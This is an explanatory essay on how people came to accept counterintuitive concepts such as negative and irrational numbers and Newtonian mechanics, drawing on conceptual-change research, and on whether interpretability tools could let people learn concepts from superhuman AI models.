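# How people came to grasp counterintuitive scientific concepts, and whether they can learn new ones from AI models

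## What is the precedent, and what is it supposed to show?

Children first meet negative numbers at eleven or twelve, on thermometers and number lines, and soon multiply them without difficulty. Yet in 1758 the English mathematician Francis Maseres published a book against them. Maseres had trained at Cambridge and could do the algebra, but he thought that a quantity less than nothing made no sense, and he wanted to remove negative solutions from algebra. William Frend was still writing algebra textbooks on the same principle in the 1790s.

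A counterintuitive concept is one that conflicts with what people expect from everyday experience or earlier learning. Negative numbers were counterintuitive to Maseres. Imaginary numbers, non-Euclidean geometry, spaces of more than three dimensions, probability and quantum mechanics also seemed absurd to able people, and schools or universities now teach all of these concepts. Some AI researchers see this as a precedent. AI systems beat the best people at a growing number of tasks, and some of what the systems have learned may be as foreign to us as negative numbers were to Maseres. Since people came to understand the earlier concepts, perhaps they can learn these too.

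A recent result gives the question some urgency. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, worked with its model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers. Alpöge announced the proof on November 20, 2026. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Independent mathematicians ran several checkers on it and found every step valid, so the theorem is true. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object that it gives people no insight, and for that reason they would not call it a proof. Whether or not they are right about the word, a correct result may arrive well before anyone can explain it.

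### What it means for a model to represent a concept

A trained model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, plus a recipe for combining them with an input. Nobody writes the parameters by hand. In the simplest case, training starts with random values, runs examples through the model, measures how far each output is from the right one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the model can turn a photograph into a label, or half a sentence into a likely next word. Anyone who has the file can read every parameter and still not understand how the model does this.

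Between input and output, the model computes intermediate numbers, called activations, in a series of layers. A layer with d units produces d numbers for each input, which define a point in a d-dimensional space. Researchers look for concepts in this space. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), which searched the chess program AlphaZero for ideas that grandmasters could learn, assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space. Write z(x) for the activations that input x produces and v for the direction. Then the score v·z(x), which measures how far z(x) reaches along v, is high when x has the concept and low when it does not. In a model that sorts photographs of animals, a "beak" direction would give high scores to sparrows and low scores to cats.

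Single units are worse candidates because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 textbook, therefore teaches students to use sparse autoencoders. These are auxiliary networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. The hope is that each direction has one meaning.

All of this rests on the fairly strong assumption that concepts lie along straight lines. Schut and colleagues concede that their method may miss concepts that don't, though they point to a good deal of evidence that many do. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds that using a sparse autoencoder already commits researchers to a theory of what concepts look like inside a network, so what they find in a model depends partly on the tool they use.

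Researchers also disagree about what counts as a machine concept. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, include any property whose value for a given input is determined by some function of the machine. This covers both "the machine refuses to answer" and "neuron 1383 fires", though few people will want to learn the latter. Schut and colleagues define a concept more narrowly, as a unit of knowledge that is useful for some task and stripped of irrelevant detail. A sensible definition for the question of what people might learn is closer to theirs. On this definition, a machine-learned concept is a pattern or distinction that a trained model represents and uses, whether or not people have a word for it. The definition requires use because an observer may be able to read patterns off the activations that play no part in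 producing the output.

### Microscope AI

Companies mostly train models to put them to work. Chris Olah, whom Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, describes as one of the first to attempt a systematic program for opening up neural networks, has proposed another use for them, called microscope AI. Evan Hubinger ("evhub") described the proposal in a November 2019 post, *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*. People would train a model to predict some body of data, without letting it act in the world. They would then use interpretability tools to find out what it had learned, and draw on that knowledge when deciding what to do. In a comment under the post, Olah credited the term to Nick Cammarata and much of the thinking to Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen.

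A microscope is easily confused with an oracle, a system that answers questions. Hubinger uses Google Translate to explain the difference. As an oracle, Google Translate gives you a translation. A microscope would be an interface to all the linguistic knowledge implicit in Google Translate, and its value would come from what people could see there rather than from the translations.

The original motive was safety. Olah thinks that agents trained by reward to act carry a wider range of accident risks than models trained only to predict. But microscopes come last among the four benefits of interpretability that Hubinger lists in Olah's order of importance, and Olah agreed that agents would probably outcompete them.

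People still pursue the idea of learning from models despite that doubt, because they can study a model while also using it. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) treats interpretability as a way to transfer knowledge from models back to people once models exceed human expertise. Schut and colleagues give the example of a system that diagnoses cancer better than doctors. Such a system is useful in itself, but doctors who learned the rationale behind its diagnoses could apply it to new cases and perhaps make new discoveries. Kim and colleagues would skip much of the analysis of a model's internals and have a cooperative language model teach people through conversation, adjusting to what each person already knows. They say they worry that people will otherwise fall further behind the systems they build.

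### What machines represent and people do not

Schut and colleagues describe two overlapping sets, where H is what humans represent and M is what the machine represents. They use "represent" and "know" more or less interchangeably. M ∩ H is what both have, and H − M is what only people have, which for a chess program is nearly everything outside chess. They want to find what is in M − H, the part that only the machine has. They think most interpretability research has tried to fit M into the overlap by looking inside models for concepts that people could already name.

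A model can be superhuman at a task, performing it better than the best people, with little or nothing in M − H. A pocket calculator does long division better than anyone but contains no new ideas. Schut and colleagues list raw computing power as one source of superhuman performance and set it aside. They look for two other sources: knowledge that people lack, and new ways of reasoning with knowledge people already have. Their target therefore includes new connections between familiar concepts.

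*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* divides the machine-only region into concepts that people could come to understand with effort, translation or a good explanation, and what it calls alien concepts, which people could never understand. The picture alone doesn't show how large the alien part is, or whether it contains anything.

H grows. A twelve-year-old's H includes negative numbers. It's hard to say whether Maseres's did, because he could calculate with them but denied that they made sense.

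### Three grades of grasp

A better description of Maseres would list what he could and could not do. The philosopher and logician Jeremy Avigad (2026) describes understanding in general this way in *Mathematical Understanding*. He observes that if someone asks what you mean when you say a student understands the concept of a group (a basic structure in algebra), you will start listing abilities, such as stating the definition, recognizing examples, telling different kinds of group apart, and applying the theorems. On this account, understanding a concept means having a set of such abilities. The set varies with the context, and an expert's is larger than a beginner's, so understanding comes in degrees even though a thing either is a group or is not.

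Avigad argues that a detailed enough account of the abilities, including which ones depend on which, already explains the behavior. This is his answer to the possible objection that abilities are only outward signs of understanding. He leaves it to other fields to find out how brains, computer programs or communities of mathematicians implement the abilities. His approach suits history, because we can't examine the mind of an eighteenth-century algebraist but can learn from his books what he could do.

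Grasping a concept can mean three things. The first is *working mastery*, the ability to use the concept correctly to calculate, predict or decide, with or without a sense of why it works. One can test it by setting new problems and marking the answers.

*Explanatory understanding* is the ability to say why a result holds and to foresee roughly what changes if the conditions change. One of Avigad's examples shows the difference. Take two numbers that are each a sum of two squares, such as 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2². Their product, 65, is again a sum of two squares, 7² + 4², and this always happens, because

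(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)².

Anyone with high-school algebra can multiply this out and confirm it, but that doesn't show where the right-hand side came from. A second proof uses complex numbers a + bi, where i² = −1. Multiplying a + bi by its mirror image a − bi gives a² + b², which is called the norm of a + bi. The norm of a product equals the product of the norms, and the theorem follows in one line.

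Explanatory understanding can be tested by changing the problem and asking for a prediction, with reasons. One such change is to ask whether the pattern also holds for numbers of the form a² + 2b². A person who has only checked the identity must start again, but one who followed the second proof will guess that it does, because a number system with the square root of −2 in place of i should behave in the same way. That guess is correct. Sums of three squares have no such number system, and the pattern fails: 3 and 5 are both sums of three squares (5 = 2² + 1² + 0²), but their product, 15, is not.

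*Intuitive understanding* is fast, reliable judgment with a concept, without calculation. A test of it must time people's answers and not let them work on paper. Most adults who hear that the temperature will go from −3 to −11 know at once that it will get colder, although 11 is larger than 3. The answers must also be right on unfamiliar cases, since people can be quick and wrong.

A person can have one of these grades of understanding without another. Kim and colleagues mention native speakers, who have strong intuition for their language but struggle to explain its rules to anyone. Avigad quotes Henri Poincaré on readers who have checked every step of a proof and still want to know why the steps come in that order. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, from 2022, mentions a long-standing complaint that quantum mechanics lets physicists calculate effectively but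 gives them no conceptual understanding. If the complaint is fair, physicists have working mastery of quantum mechanics alone.

The distinction matters for machine concepts because the obvious ways to test a learner cover only one side of it. Kim and colleagues suggest showing people new examples, asking whether the concept applies, and comparing their answers with the machine's. Where nobody can get the machine's answer, they would look at results, such as whether a chess player's rating goes up. Both methods test working mastery, so a person could pass either one without knowing why the concept works.

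### The precedent argument

The physicist Matthew Schwartz comes close to the argument in *Modern Machine Learning and Particle Physics* (2021). He reports that neural networks now sort the debris of particle collisions better than the methods physicists had worked out from first principles, and that the subtle correlations behind this advantage have no simple interpretation. But what counts as simple depends on the person. The sine function is not simple to a fifth grader. The Dirac equation, which describes the electron, can be written with five symbols, but by his count it takes twenty years of education to understand. Schwartz thinks the most promising way forward is for people to build a new language and new tools for interpreting what the machines produce, much as they become familiar with a foreign culture or a new kind of music. Kim and colleagues end their paper with a similar hope,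 that language models will let people expand their knowledge as they have repeatedly done before when technology changed.

Set out in steps, the argument has four premises:

1. Certain concepts were once counterintuitive even to experts.
2. Many people now grasp them.
3. Notation, tools and training brought this about, with no change in the human brain.
4. The concepts in superhuman models are similar in the respects that matter.

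Therefore people can come to grasp the concepts in superhuman models too, given suitable notation, tools and training.

If the argument works, it supports what *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* calls Explanatory Optimism. The strong version holds that humans can understand everything important to an intelligence's behavior, given enough time, good explanations and aids to memory and thought. The weak version replaces "everything" with "most". Both versions cover only some class of intelligences, which the paper leaves for others to define. The paper conjectures both versions without arguing for them, so a historical argument would fill a gap.

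"Grasp" in premise 2 could mean any of the three grades, and the conclusion holds only for the grade that the history supports. If most people have only working mastery of an old concept, that case is a precedent for working mastery and nothing higher. Acceptance is an even weaker precedent, because a concept can become accepted as its objectors die and children take their teacher's word for it.

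Premise 3 is a causal claim. About ten generations separate Maseres from today's pupils, which is little time for evolution to have caused the difference between them. But ruling out biology does not show that notation, tools and training caused it. One would also want cases in which people failed without a particular notation or tool and succeeded once they had it.

Premise 4 extends the argument from the past to the future. It is the only one of the four that history cannot settle, if only because human minds came up with all the earlier concepts. It also covers only learning the concept. Somebody must first extract the concept from the network, a step with no obvious counterpart in the history of negative numbers.

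Schwartz accepts that premise 4 may be false. He writes that the understanding physicists want may be beyond human intelligence, or may take a hundred or a thousand years of study, where quantum field theory takes twenty. People would then have to live with results they cannot understand. He does not seem to find that terrible, since he already benefits from sound economic policy without understanding economics.

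## What changes in a learner's mind when a counterintuitive theory is learned?

The precedent argument depends on people now grasping concepts that were once counterintuitive, in large part because of training. Psychologists and physics teachers have tested a smaller version of this claim on children and students, who in a few years go through some of the changes that took scientists centuries. Their results suggest that training can give people working mastery and explanatory understanding of a counterintuitive theory, but that the older way of thinking persists and slows them down.

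Learners usually have beliefs about a subject before they are taught it. Children, for example, tend to believe that living things are the ones that move by themselves, that air is empty space, and that a moving object needs something to keep it going. An intuitive theory is a set of untaught beliefs like these that people use to explain a domain such as motion, matter or life. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, each theory covers only one domain, and few researchers believe that people have a single intuitive theory of everything.

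Many lessons only add facts to concepts a learner already has, as when a child learns that otters eat sea urchins. Learning that plants are alive is harder for a child who thinks "alive" means "moves by itself", because she also has to change her concept of life. Learning that reorganizes existing concepts in this way is called conceptual change.

### What has to change

In *Accommodation of a Scientific Conception* (1982), George Posner and colleagues, who had interviewed college students learning special relativity, compared students to scientists deciding whether to give up a theory. On their account, a learner changes her mind under four conditions: she is dissatisfied with her present conception, she can make sense of the new one, she finds it plausible, and it promises to be fruitful, for instance by helping her solve problems she couldn't solve before. Maseres did not meet the second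 condition, because he could calculate with negative numbers but couldn't make sense of them.

On this theory, teachers should show students something their ideas can't explain and then offer a better idea. But a student can only be dissatisfied with a belief she knows she has. Kenneth Strike and Posner conceded ten years later that their theory had been too rational, since students have never put some of their misconceptions into words.

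The four conditions cover when a learner will switch theories, but not what the switch consists of. The Harvard psychologist Susan Carey thinks that children's theories change the way scientific theories do, with some concepts splitting and others merging. Young children treat weight and density as a single concept, heaviness, and may say that a crumb of styrofoam weighs nothing because they cannot feel it. To learn the physics, they must split this concept in two. In biology, they must merge animals and plants, which they used to think had little in common, into the concept of living things. Carey and Marianne Wiser found a historical parallel in seventeenth-century Florentine experimenters, who worked with early thermometers but did not distinguish heat from temperature.

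Michelene Chi, another psychologist, thinks students struggle with heat and electric current because they think of both as substances, which an object can hold and a wall can block, whereas in physics both are processes. Correcting details about the substance won't turn it into a process, so students have to move the whole concept into another category, which they may not have yet. James Slotta and Chi (2006) therefore taught undergraduates about the category before giving them a text on electricity. These students then explained current better than a comparison group did. Ayush Gupta, David Hammer and Edward Redish objected in 2010 that physicists themselves, when it is convenient, talk about heat and current as things that flow. If so, experts keep both categories and know when each is appropriate.

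Stella Vosniadou and William Brewer (1992), in *Mental Models of the Earth*, studied what children believe while their idea of the earth is changing. They asked 60 American schoolchildren dozens of questions about the earth, such as whether you could walk to its edge and fall off. Twenty-three children consistently described a sphere. Many of the others had combined what adults told them with their own beliefs that the ground is flat and that things fall down unless something holds them up. Twelve described a hollow ball with people living on flat ground inside it. Eight described two earths, a round one in the sky and a flat one underfoot. Vosniadou calls these combinations synthetic models. All of these children could say that the earth is round, so asking learners for the correct statement is not enough to test whether they understand it.

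Andrea diSessa doubts that novices have a theory at all. In *Toward an Epistemology of Physics* (1993), he describes intuitive physics as a large collection of fragments, each of which comes to mind in some situations and not in others. One of them is that closer means stronger, which is true of fires and lamps. A student asked why summer is warm may apply this fragment and answer that the earth is nearer to the sun in summer. She may never have believed this before she was asked. On diSessa's view, the teacher has no false theory to replace. The fragments are mostly useful, and students need to learn where each one applies.

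People with a theory should answer related questions consistently, while people with fragments should be swayed by wording and context. Vosniadou and Brewer could fit 49 of their 60 children each to a single model, which favors theories. But when Gavin Nobes and Georgia Panagiotaki gave similar questions to adults in 2007, many made the same mistakes as the children, apparently because they found the questions ambiguous. And when diSessa, Nicole Gillespie and Jennifer Esterly (2004) repeated a study of children's ideas about force by Vosniadou and a colleague, they found far less consistency than the original had. The question remains unsettled, but for mechanics, at least, fragments seem to describe many novices better.

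### Learning the symbol before the meaning

Splitting and merging work on concepts the learner already has. It is harder to explain how she could acquire a concept she has no materials for. Carey's answer is a process she calls bootstrapping, after an idea from the philosopher W. V. Quine. In *Bootstrapping & the origin of concepts*, Carey (2004) applies it to the history of mathematics as well as to children, and points out that the concept of number once covered only the positive integers. Her best-known example is how children learn what counting words mean.

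Infants have two ways to track quantity. They can hold about three objects in mind individually and notice if one goes missing. They can also compare larger collections roughly, telling eight from sixteen but not eight from nine. Neither ability lets them think of exactly seven objects.

At around two, many children learn to recite "one, two, three, four, five" much as they would learn "eeny, meeny, miny, moe". *Absence perception and the philosophy of zero*, which outlines Carey's proposal, says that at this stage the list has an order but no meaning. Children usually begin to understand "one" between 24 and 30 months, according to *How to grow a self*. A child who has just reached this point will give you one fish if you ask for one, but if you ask for three or five, you get some number greater than one, because all the other number words still mean something like "some".

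Months later she learns "two", then "three" and perhaps "four", by attaching each word to collections small enough to take in at a glance. *Introducing Mr. Three* discusses one possible reason why learning these words is slow, which is that number is a property of a collection, while most words small children know name single things or properties such as color and shape.

Then she notices that each next word in the list goes with one more thing in the collection. She has seen this for the first few numbers and concludes that it holds for the rest. "Seven" and "eight", which she may have been reciting for a year or more, now have exact meanings. Until then they were placeholders, and what little meaning they had came from their position in the list.

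The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that nothing like this could happen. Suppose that learning a word means guessing what it stands for and checking the guess. To guess that "seven" stands for exactly seven, a child must already be able to think of exactly seven. She can learn a new label for a concept or combine concepts she already has, but she cannot learn a basic concept that she could not think of before. Fodor concluded that basic concepts must be innate, and he counted a surprisingly large number of concepts as basic.

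Carey (2014), in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*, accepts that children start with rich innate concepts but argues that their later conceptual systems break radically from their early ones. She replies to Fodor that people can learn in ways other than guessing and checking. A child can learn what "seven" means without ever framing the hypothesis that it means seven. The child first learns a list of words in order, which requires no number concepts, and later maps the list onto what she knows about small collections. This reply depends on the dual factor theory of meaning, which Carey describes in *Concept Innateness Concept Continuity and Bootstrapping* (2011). It holds that a concept's content comes partly from its connection to things in the world and partly from its role in thinking, so a symbol can have a role before it has a full meaning.

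A defender of Fodor will ask how the child manages the last step. She has to generalize from "one more than two" to "one more than any number", which looks a lot like the concept she is supposed to be acquiring. Lance Rips, Amber Bloomfield and Jennifer Asmuth add that three or four examples don't determine the rule. For all the child has seen, the numbers might run to some point and start over, like the hours on a clock. Carey can answer that people often draw inductions from a few cases without being able to justify them. That is true, but much of the explanation then depends on what makes this induction more natural than the alternatives.

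There is also evidence that the last step is less sudden than Carey's account suggests. In *Does Learning to Count Involve a Semantic Induction?* (2012), Kathryn Davidson, Kortney Eng and David Barner tested children who could already count out the right number of objects on request. Many could not say whether a box of five things would hold six or seven after someone put in one more. These children had learned to count before they understood why counting works.

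Other philosophers accept that people can learn basic concepts but doubt that bootstrapping is the only explanation. Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Beyond the building blocks model*, argue that other processes can also produce such concepts, and that "bootstrapping" refers to several different processes. Computer models of concept learning mostly avoid Fodor's problem. *Probabilistic Learning and Psychological Similarity* gives the example of a program that learns new handwritten characters by recombining strokes that its designers built in.

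One can agree with Fodor in principle and with Carey in practice. A logician can define "exactly seven" using only "there is", "and", "not" and "is the same as", so perhaps the child always had the raw materials. But the definition is too long for any two-year-old to hold in mind, so she needs the list of number words. The order in which people learn concepts matters for similar reasons. *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition* describes learners who store each concept they build and use it as a part of the next one. In four experiments with 570 people, participants who saw the same evidence in a different order formed different concepts.

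### What a physics course changes

Newtonian mechanics is a good test of training because many people study it and almost everyone starts with beliefs that contradict it. By Newton's third law, a heavy truck and a small car push on each other with equal force when they collide, but most students expect the truck to push harder. The collision affects the car more because the same force changes the motion of a smaller mass more.

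David Hestenes, Malcolm Wells and Gregg Swackhamer published the Force Concept Inventory in 1992 to find out how many students still think in the old way after a course. The test is multiple choice, has 30 questions in its standard version, and requires no calculation. The wrong answers are the ones common sense suggests, so students who have only memorized formulas will find them tempting. When Eric Mazur, a physicist at Harvard, gave his class an earlier test of this sort, a student asked whether to answer according to what he had taught them or how they usually thought about these things.

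Richard Hake (1998) collected results for 6,542 students in 62 courses, mostly from this test, for *Interactive-Engagement Versus Traditional Methods*. Classes start at different levels, so he measured what share of the possible improvement each class achieved:

g = (final score − initial score) / (100 − initial score), with scores in percent.

A class that goes from 40 to 55 percent has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, so its g is 0.25. The 14 courses that relied on lectures, scripted lab work and standard problems averaged a g of 0.23. The 48 courses that Hake classed as interactive, where students worked on conceptual questions and got immediate feedback from one another or the teacher, averaged 0.48. Most of the interactive courses reached 0.3, while none of the lecture courses did.

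Instructors chose whether to send Hake their results for this survey, so those with disappointing results may have withheld them. Teachers who adopt new methods may also be keener or better. The gap is large enough that these biases probably do not explain all of it. Even in the interactive courses, though, students on average made less than half of the possible improvement.

Solving standard problems seems to do little for students' conceptual understanding. In *Students Do Not Overcome Conceptual Difficulties After Solving 1000 Traditional Problems*, Eunsook Kim and Sung-Jae Pak (2002) studied 27 Korean university students who had worked through about 1,500 physics problems on average. The students had little difficulty with the formulas and mathematics but still had many of the usual misconceptions, and those who had solved more problems did not understand the concepts noticeably better.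 So students can learn to solve textbook mechanics problems and still understand very little of why the answers are right. Students of quantum mechanics have comparable trouble.

The inventory is an imperfect test of explanatory understanding, because students choose answers without giving reasons. It may also measure more than one thing. Douglas Huffman and Patricia Heller found in 1995 that students' answers to questions about the same concept were only weakly related. diSessa would expect this result if students have fragments of knowledge and are learning, question by question, where to use them.

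### Whether the old theory goes away

A student who now gives the right answer about the truck may have lost the old belief or may be overruling it. Her answer would be the same in either case, so Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel measured how long people took to answer. In *Scientific Knowledge Suppresses but Does Not Supplant Earlier Intuitions* (2012), they had 150 college students judge 200 short statements true or false as quickly as possible. Half of the statements had the same answer in science and in intuition, such as "the moon revolves around the Earth". The other half were worded the same way but had different answers in science and in intuition, such as "the Earth revolves around the sun".

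Scientific American's *Your Scientific Reasoning Is More Flawed Than You Think* reports that students made more mistakes on the conflicting statements and took almost half a second longer over them. If learning had erased the old theories, both halves of the statements should have been equally easy. The conflict showed up for 86 percent of the 50 concepts covered, from fractions to evolution.

Another possible explanation is that students never learned the counterintuitive material properly, and there is some evidence for this. *Ghosts of Theories Past* (Shtulman and Valcarcel, 2011) reports accuracy by subject for a smaller group of 65 students, who got only 50 percent of the conflicting statements in mechanics right and 47 percent of those in evolution, about what they would have got by guessing. In those subjects, they may have had no scientific theory to coexist with the old one. Physiology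 is better evidence of coexistence, because students got 71 percent of the conflicting statements right and still took half a second longer over them.

People who certainly know the science provide an even better test. Shtulman and Harrington (2016), in *Tensions Between Science and Intuition Across the Lifespan*, gave the 200 statements to 104 younger adults (average age 19.6) and 48 older adults (average age 65.1), ten of whom were science professors. The table shows each group's extra errors on conflicting statements, in percentage points, and the extra time its correct answers took.

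| Group | People | Extra errors | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger adults | 104 | 18 points | 0.36 s |
| Older adults, not professors | 27 | 20 points | 0.72 s |
| Humanities professors | 11 | 13 points | 0.82 s |
| Science professors | 10 | 9 points | 0.46 s |

Scientific training clearly reduced errors. Shtulman and Harrington conclude that it did not reduce the delay, because the differences in delay among the three older groups were not statistically significant. But a delay of 0.46 seconds is much shorter than one of 0.82, and the study had only ten science professors, so it could easily have missed a real improvement.

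The longer delay among older people is also less striking because they were slower at everything, and fractions alone account for more than a third of the difference between the age groups. But the delay had certainly not faded after four more decades of knowing the science. It also doesn't seem to be shorter in topics where children change their minds early. The average times in Shtulman and Valcarcel's table show a delay of 0.38 seconds for those topics and 0.30 for topics where children change their minds late, although the text of the 2011 paper says the delay is shorter for the early topics.

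Shtulman and Harrington also use their results against diSessa. The delay appeared for at least four of the five concepts in every subject, and even scientists showed it, although nobody would call scientists' beliefs fragmented. Neither point is decisive, first because they had picked concepts on which earlier research had already found misconceptions, so we should expect conflict across most of them. Second, diSessa thinks that experts keep their fragments and use them better, so on his view scientists should show some conflict too.

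Time pressure has a similar effect on beliefs about purpose. Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013), in *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies*, asked physical scientists to judge explanations such as "moss forms around rocks in order to stop soil erosion". Scientists who had only about three seconds per item accepted more of these explanations than scientists with unlimited time. The scientists accepted fewer than college students did, but so did humanities academics in a follow-up, and the British Psychological Society notes that the scientists did no better than the academics. A long education in any subject seems to help, with science adding little beyond that. But some of the items are ambiguous. A physicist in a hurry might accept that the earth has an ozone layer "to protect it from UV light" and mean only that the layer does protect it.

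Part of the delay may come from how often people hear words together, rather than from theories. People hear "tiger" and "alive" together more often than "mushroom" and "alive", which could by itself make the second pair slower to judge. Shtulman and Legare (2020), in *Competing Explanations of Competing Explanations*, tested this with 134 students. For each statement, they measured how often its words occur together in ordinary language and how well it fits an intuitive theory, for example whether people think the thing in question moves by itself. Both measures predicted speed and accuracy, but fit with the theory explained three to five times more of the variation.

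Many people with Alzheimer's disease say that the sun and the wind are alive, even with all the time they want to answer, and rarely mention plants when asked for examples of living things. Shtulman and Young (2019), in *Why Do Logically Incompatible Beliefs Seem Psychologically Compatible?*, take this to mean that the patients have lost the scientific theory but still have the one they built as children. The patients may instead have forgotten the scientific answer and worked out the childish one afresh. That explanation seems less likely for healthy physics experts, whose brain scans show more activity in areas linked to detecting errors and holding back responses when they correctly reject a plausible but impossible electric circuit. These areas have many functions, so the scans are consistent with the experts suppressing an old belief but don't prove it.

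### Whether teaching can remove the conflict

If the old theory survives, better teaching might still stop it from getting in the way. Shtulman and Young (2024), in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, distinguish two ways this could work. Learners might think of the scientific answer straight away, which would make them both more accurate and faster. Or they might still think of both answers but get better at choosing between them, which would improve their accuracy but not their speed.

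In Shtulman and Young's first experiment, 100 undergraduates judged statements about life and matter. Between statements, some saw scientific pictures, such as a force diagram before a statement about weight, while others saw everyday pictures, such as dumbbells, or no pictures. The scientific pictures made people somewhat more accurate but no faster. They helped about as much with intuitive statements as with counterintuitive ones, so they may just have made people pay more attention, though the researchers doubt it.

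In the second, more convincing experiment, 138 undergraduates took a seven-minute tutorial on either life or matter that explained the science and directly challenged common misconceptions. Their accuracy on counterintuitive statements about the subject they studied rose from 81 to 92 percent, and the gap in accuracy between intuitive and counterintuitive statements shrank from ten percentage points to four. The gap did not shrink for the other subject. Everyone answered faster with practice, but the tutorial did not further shorten the delay on counterintuitive statements. Elementary-school children who took a shorter version also became more accurate but not faster.

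People trained for only seven minutes and took this test directly afterward, so the experiment cannot show what years of daily use would do. The results from professors are the closest evidence on that, but most of the professors were judging statements well outside their own fields. A biologist who studies reactions inside cells may think about whether plants are alive no more often than anyone else does. Other studies that Shtulman and Young cite found that scientists judged counterintuitive statements faster than non-scientists did, though still more slowly than intuitive ones.

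The delay in the 2024 experiments was only about an eighth of a second, on judgments that took about a second in all. Someone who answers that quickly and is right nine times out of ten has a fairly good intuition by ordinary standards. It is not as effortless as her intuition about bricks and tigers, and it may be least reliable when she is tired or in a hurry. Errors in probability are also said to persist after instruction.

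Shtulman and Young think that teachers should warn students to expect the conflict rather than keep trying to eliminate it. They even count the conflict as a sign of success, because a student who has only the intuitive theory has no other theory to conflict with it.

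## Why did negative, irrational and imaginary numbers take centuries to be accepted?

The mathematicians who first met negative, irrational and imaginary numbers had a clear idea of what a number was, and the new ones did not fit it, so most of their objections were sensible. Unlike students today, they also had no teacher who knew that these numbers worked.

### Irrational numbers

Greek mathematicians of the fifth century BCE thought of a number as a collection of units. They could describe two lengths with numbers if some unit fitted a whole number of times into each. A half-foot rod fits six times into a line of 3 feet and five times into one of 2½ feet. The side and diagonal of a square have no common unit, however small, although it was natural to assume that any two lengths would.

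By Pythagoras's theorem, a square with side 1 has a diagonal of √2. Suppose √2 = p/q, where p and q are whole numbers with no common factor. Then p² = 2q², so p² is even, and p must be even too, because the square of an odd number is odd. Write p = 2r. Then 4r² = 2q², so q² = 2r², and q is also even. But then p and q share the factor 2, which contradicts the assumption. So no fraction equals √2, and no unit of length fits a whole number of times into both the side and the diagonal.

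The Greeks reasonably concluded that the diagonal has a length but that no number measures it. Geometry relied on statements such as "A is to B as C is to D", which now lacked a definition that covered lengths like the diagonal. In the fourth century BCE, Eudoxus supplied one that needs no common unit. The two ratios are equal if, for every pair of whole numbers m and n, n copies of A compare with m copies of B in the same way (greater, equal or less) as n copies of C compare with m copies of D. In a square, five diagonals are longer than seven sides, but two diagonals are shorter than three sides, so the ratio of diagonal to side lies between 7/5 and 3/2. Other choices of m and n narrow the range further. The comparisons come out the same way in a square of any size, so the ratio is the same in every square.

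This was an exact theory of irrational ratios, but it didn't turn them into numbers. The historian Antoni Malet points out that in Euclid a ratio is neither a number nor a magnitude. People who needed answers calculated with irrational quantities anyway. Babylonian scribes had been approximating √2 since about 1800 BCE, and Malet thinks that algebra and commercial arithmetic books did much to change the concept of ratio in the sixteenth century. In 1544 the German algebraist Michael Stifel acknowledged that irrational numbers gave correct results in geometry, but he doubted that they were true numbers because he could never finish writing one down. Simon Stevin, who promoted decimal fractions, had no such doubts in 1585. By Newton's time most mathematicians treated √2 as a number, though they still had to use the length of a line to define it.

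Richard Dedekind disliked having to do this when he taught calculus in Zurich in 1858. His solution, which he published in 1872, starts with only fractions. He divided all the fractions into a left class and a right class, with everything on the left smaller than everything on the right, and called such a division a cut. For √2, the right class contains the positive fractions whose squares are greater than 2, and the left class contains all the others. The left class has no largest member and the right class has no smallest, so no fraction marks the boundary. Dedekind used this cut to define a new number, √2. He then defined arithmetic on cuts and could prove that √2 × √3 = √6, which he believed nobody had properly proved before.

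The mathematician David Mumford notes in *What’s so Baffling About Negative Numbers?* that Eudoxus's comparisons already make the same cut as Dedekind's. But Eudoxus got his ratios from geometry and only had to say when two of them were equal, while Dedekind also had to supply the numbers. Dedekind observed that all of Euclid's constructions would still work in a space full of gaps, so geometry had never guaranteed that every cut has a number.

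### Negative numbers

A basket can't hold fewer than zero apples, and a stick can't have a length below zero. If numbers only count or measure such things, taking 8 from 5 is impossible.

Chinese and Indian mathematicians seem to have had little trouble with this. The *Nine Chapters on the Mathematical Art*, a Chinese collection from about the first century CE, includes problems about buying and selling livestock. One of them, with C, S and P for the prices of a cow, a sheep and a pig, amounts to three equations:

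2C + 5S − 13P = 1000

3C − 9S + 3P = 0

−5C + 6S + 8P = −600

Officials laid out the coefficients with rods on a board. The commentator Liu Hui explained in 263 CE that red rods stood for gains and black rods for losses. Multiplying the first equation by 3 and the second by 2, then subtracting, removes C, the price of a cow. The sheep coefficient becomes 15 − (−18) = 33, so the method needs a rule for subtracting a negative number, which the *Nine Chapters* states correctly. The solution is 1,200 coins for a cow, 500 for a sheep and 300 for a pig.

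In India, Brahmagupta stated rules for "fortunes" and "debts" in 628, including the rule that the product of two debts is a fortune. No record survives of how anyone arrived at these rules. Five centuries later, Bhaskara II considered a triangle with a base of 9 and sides of 10 and 17, and asked where the perpendicular from the opposite corner meets the base. His formula gave −6, and he explained that the point lies 6 units from the corner of the base "in the contrary direction", outside the base.

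European mathematicians did a lot of extra work to avoid negative numbers. Girolamo Cardano's *Ars Magna* (1545) split the cubic equation into 13 cases so that all the terms on both sides would be positive. Galileo's law of falling bodies covers the whole flight of a cannonball if upward speeds are positive and downward speeds are negative. Mumford points out that Galileo instead analyzed the falling half of the curve and then reversed it to get the rising half.

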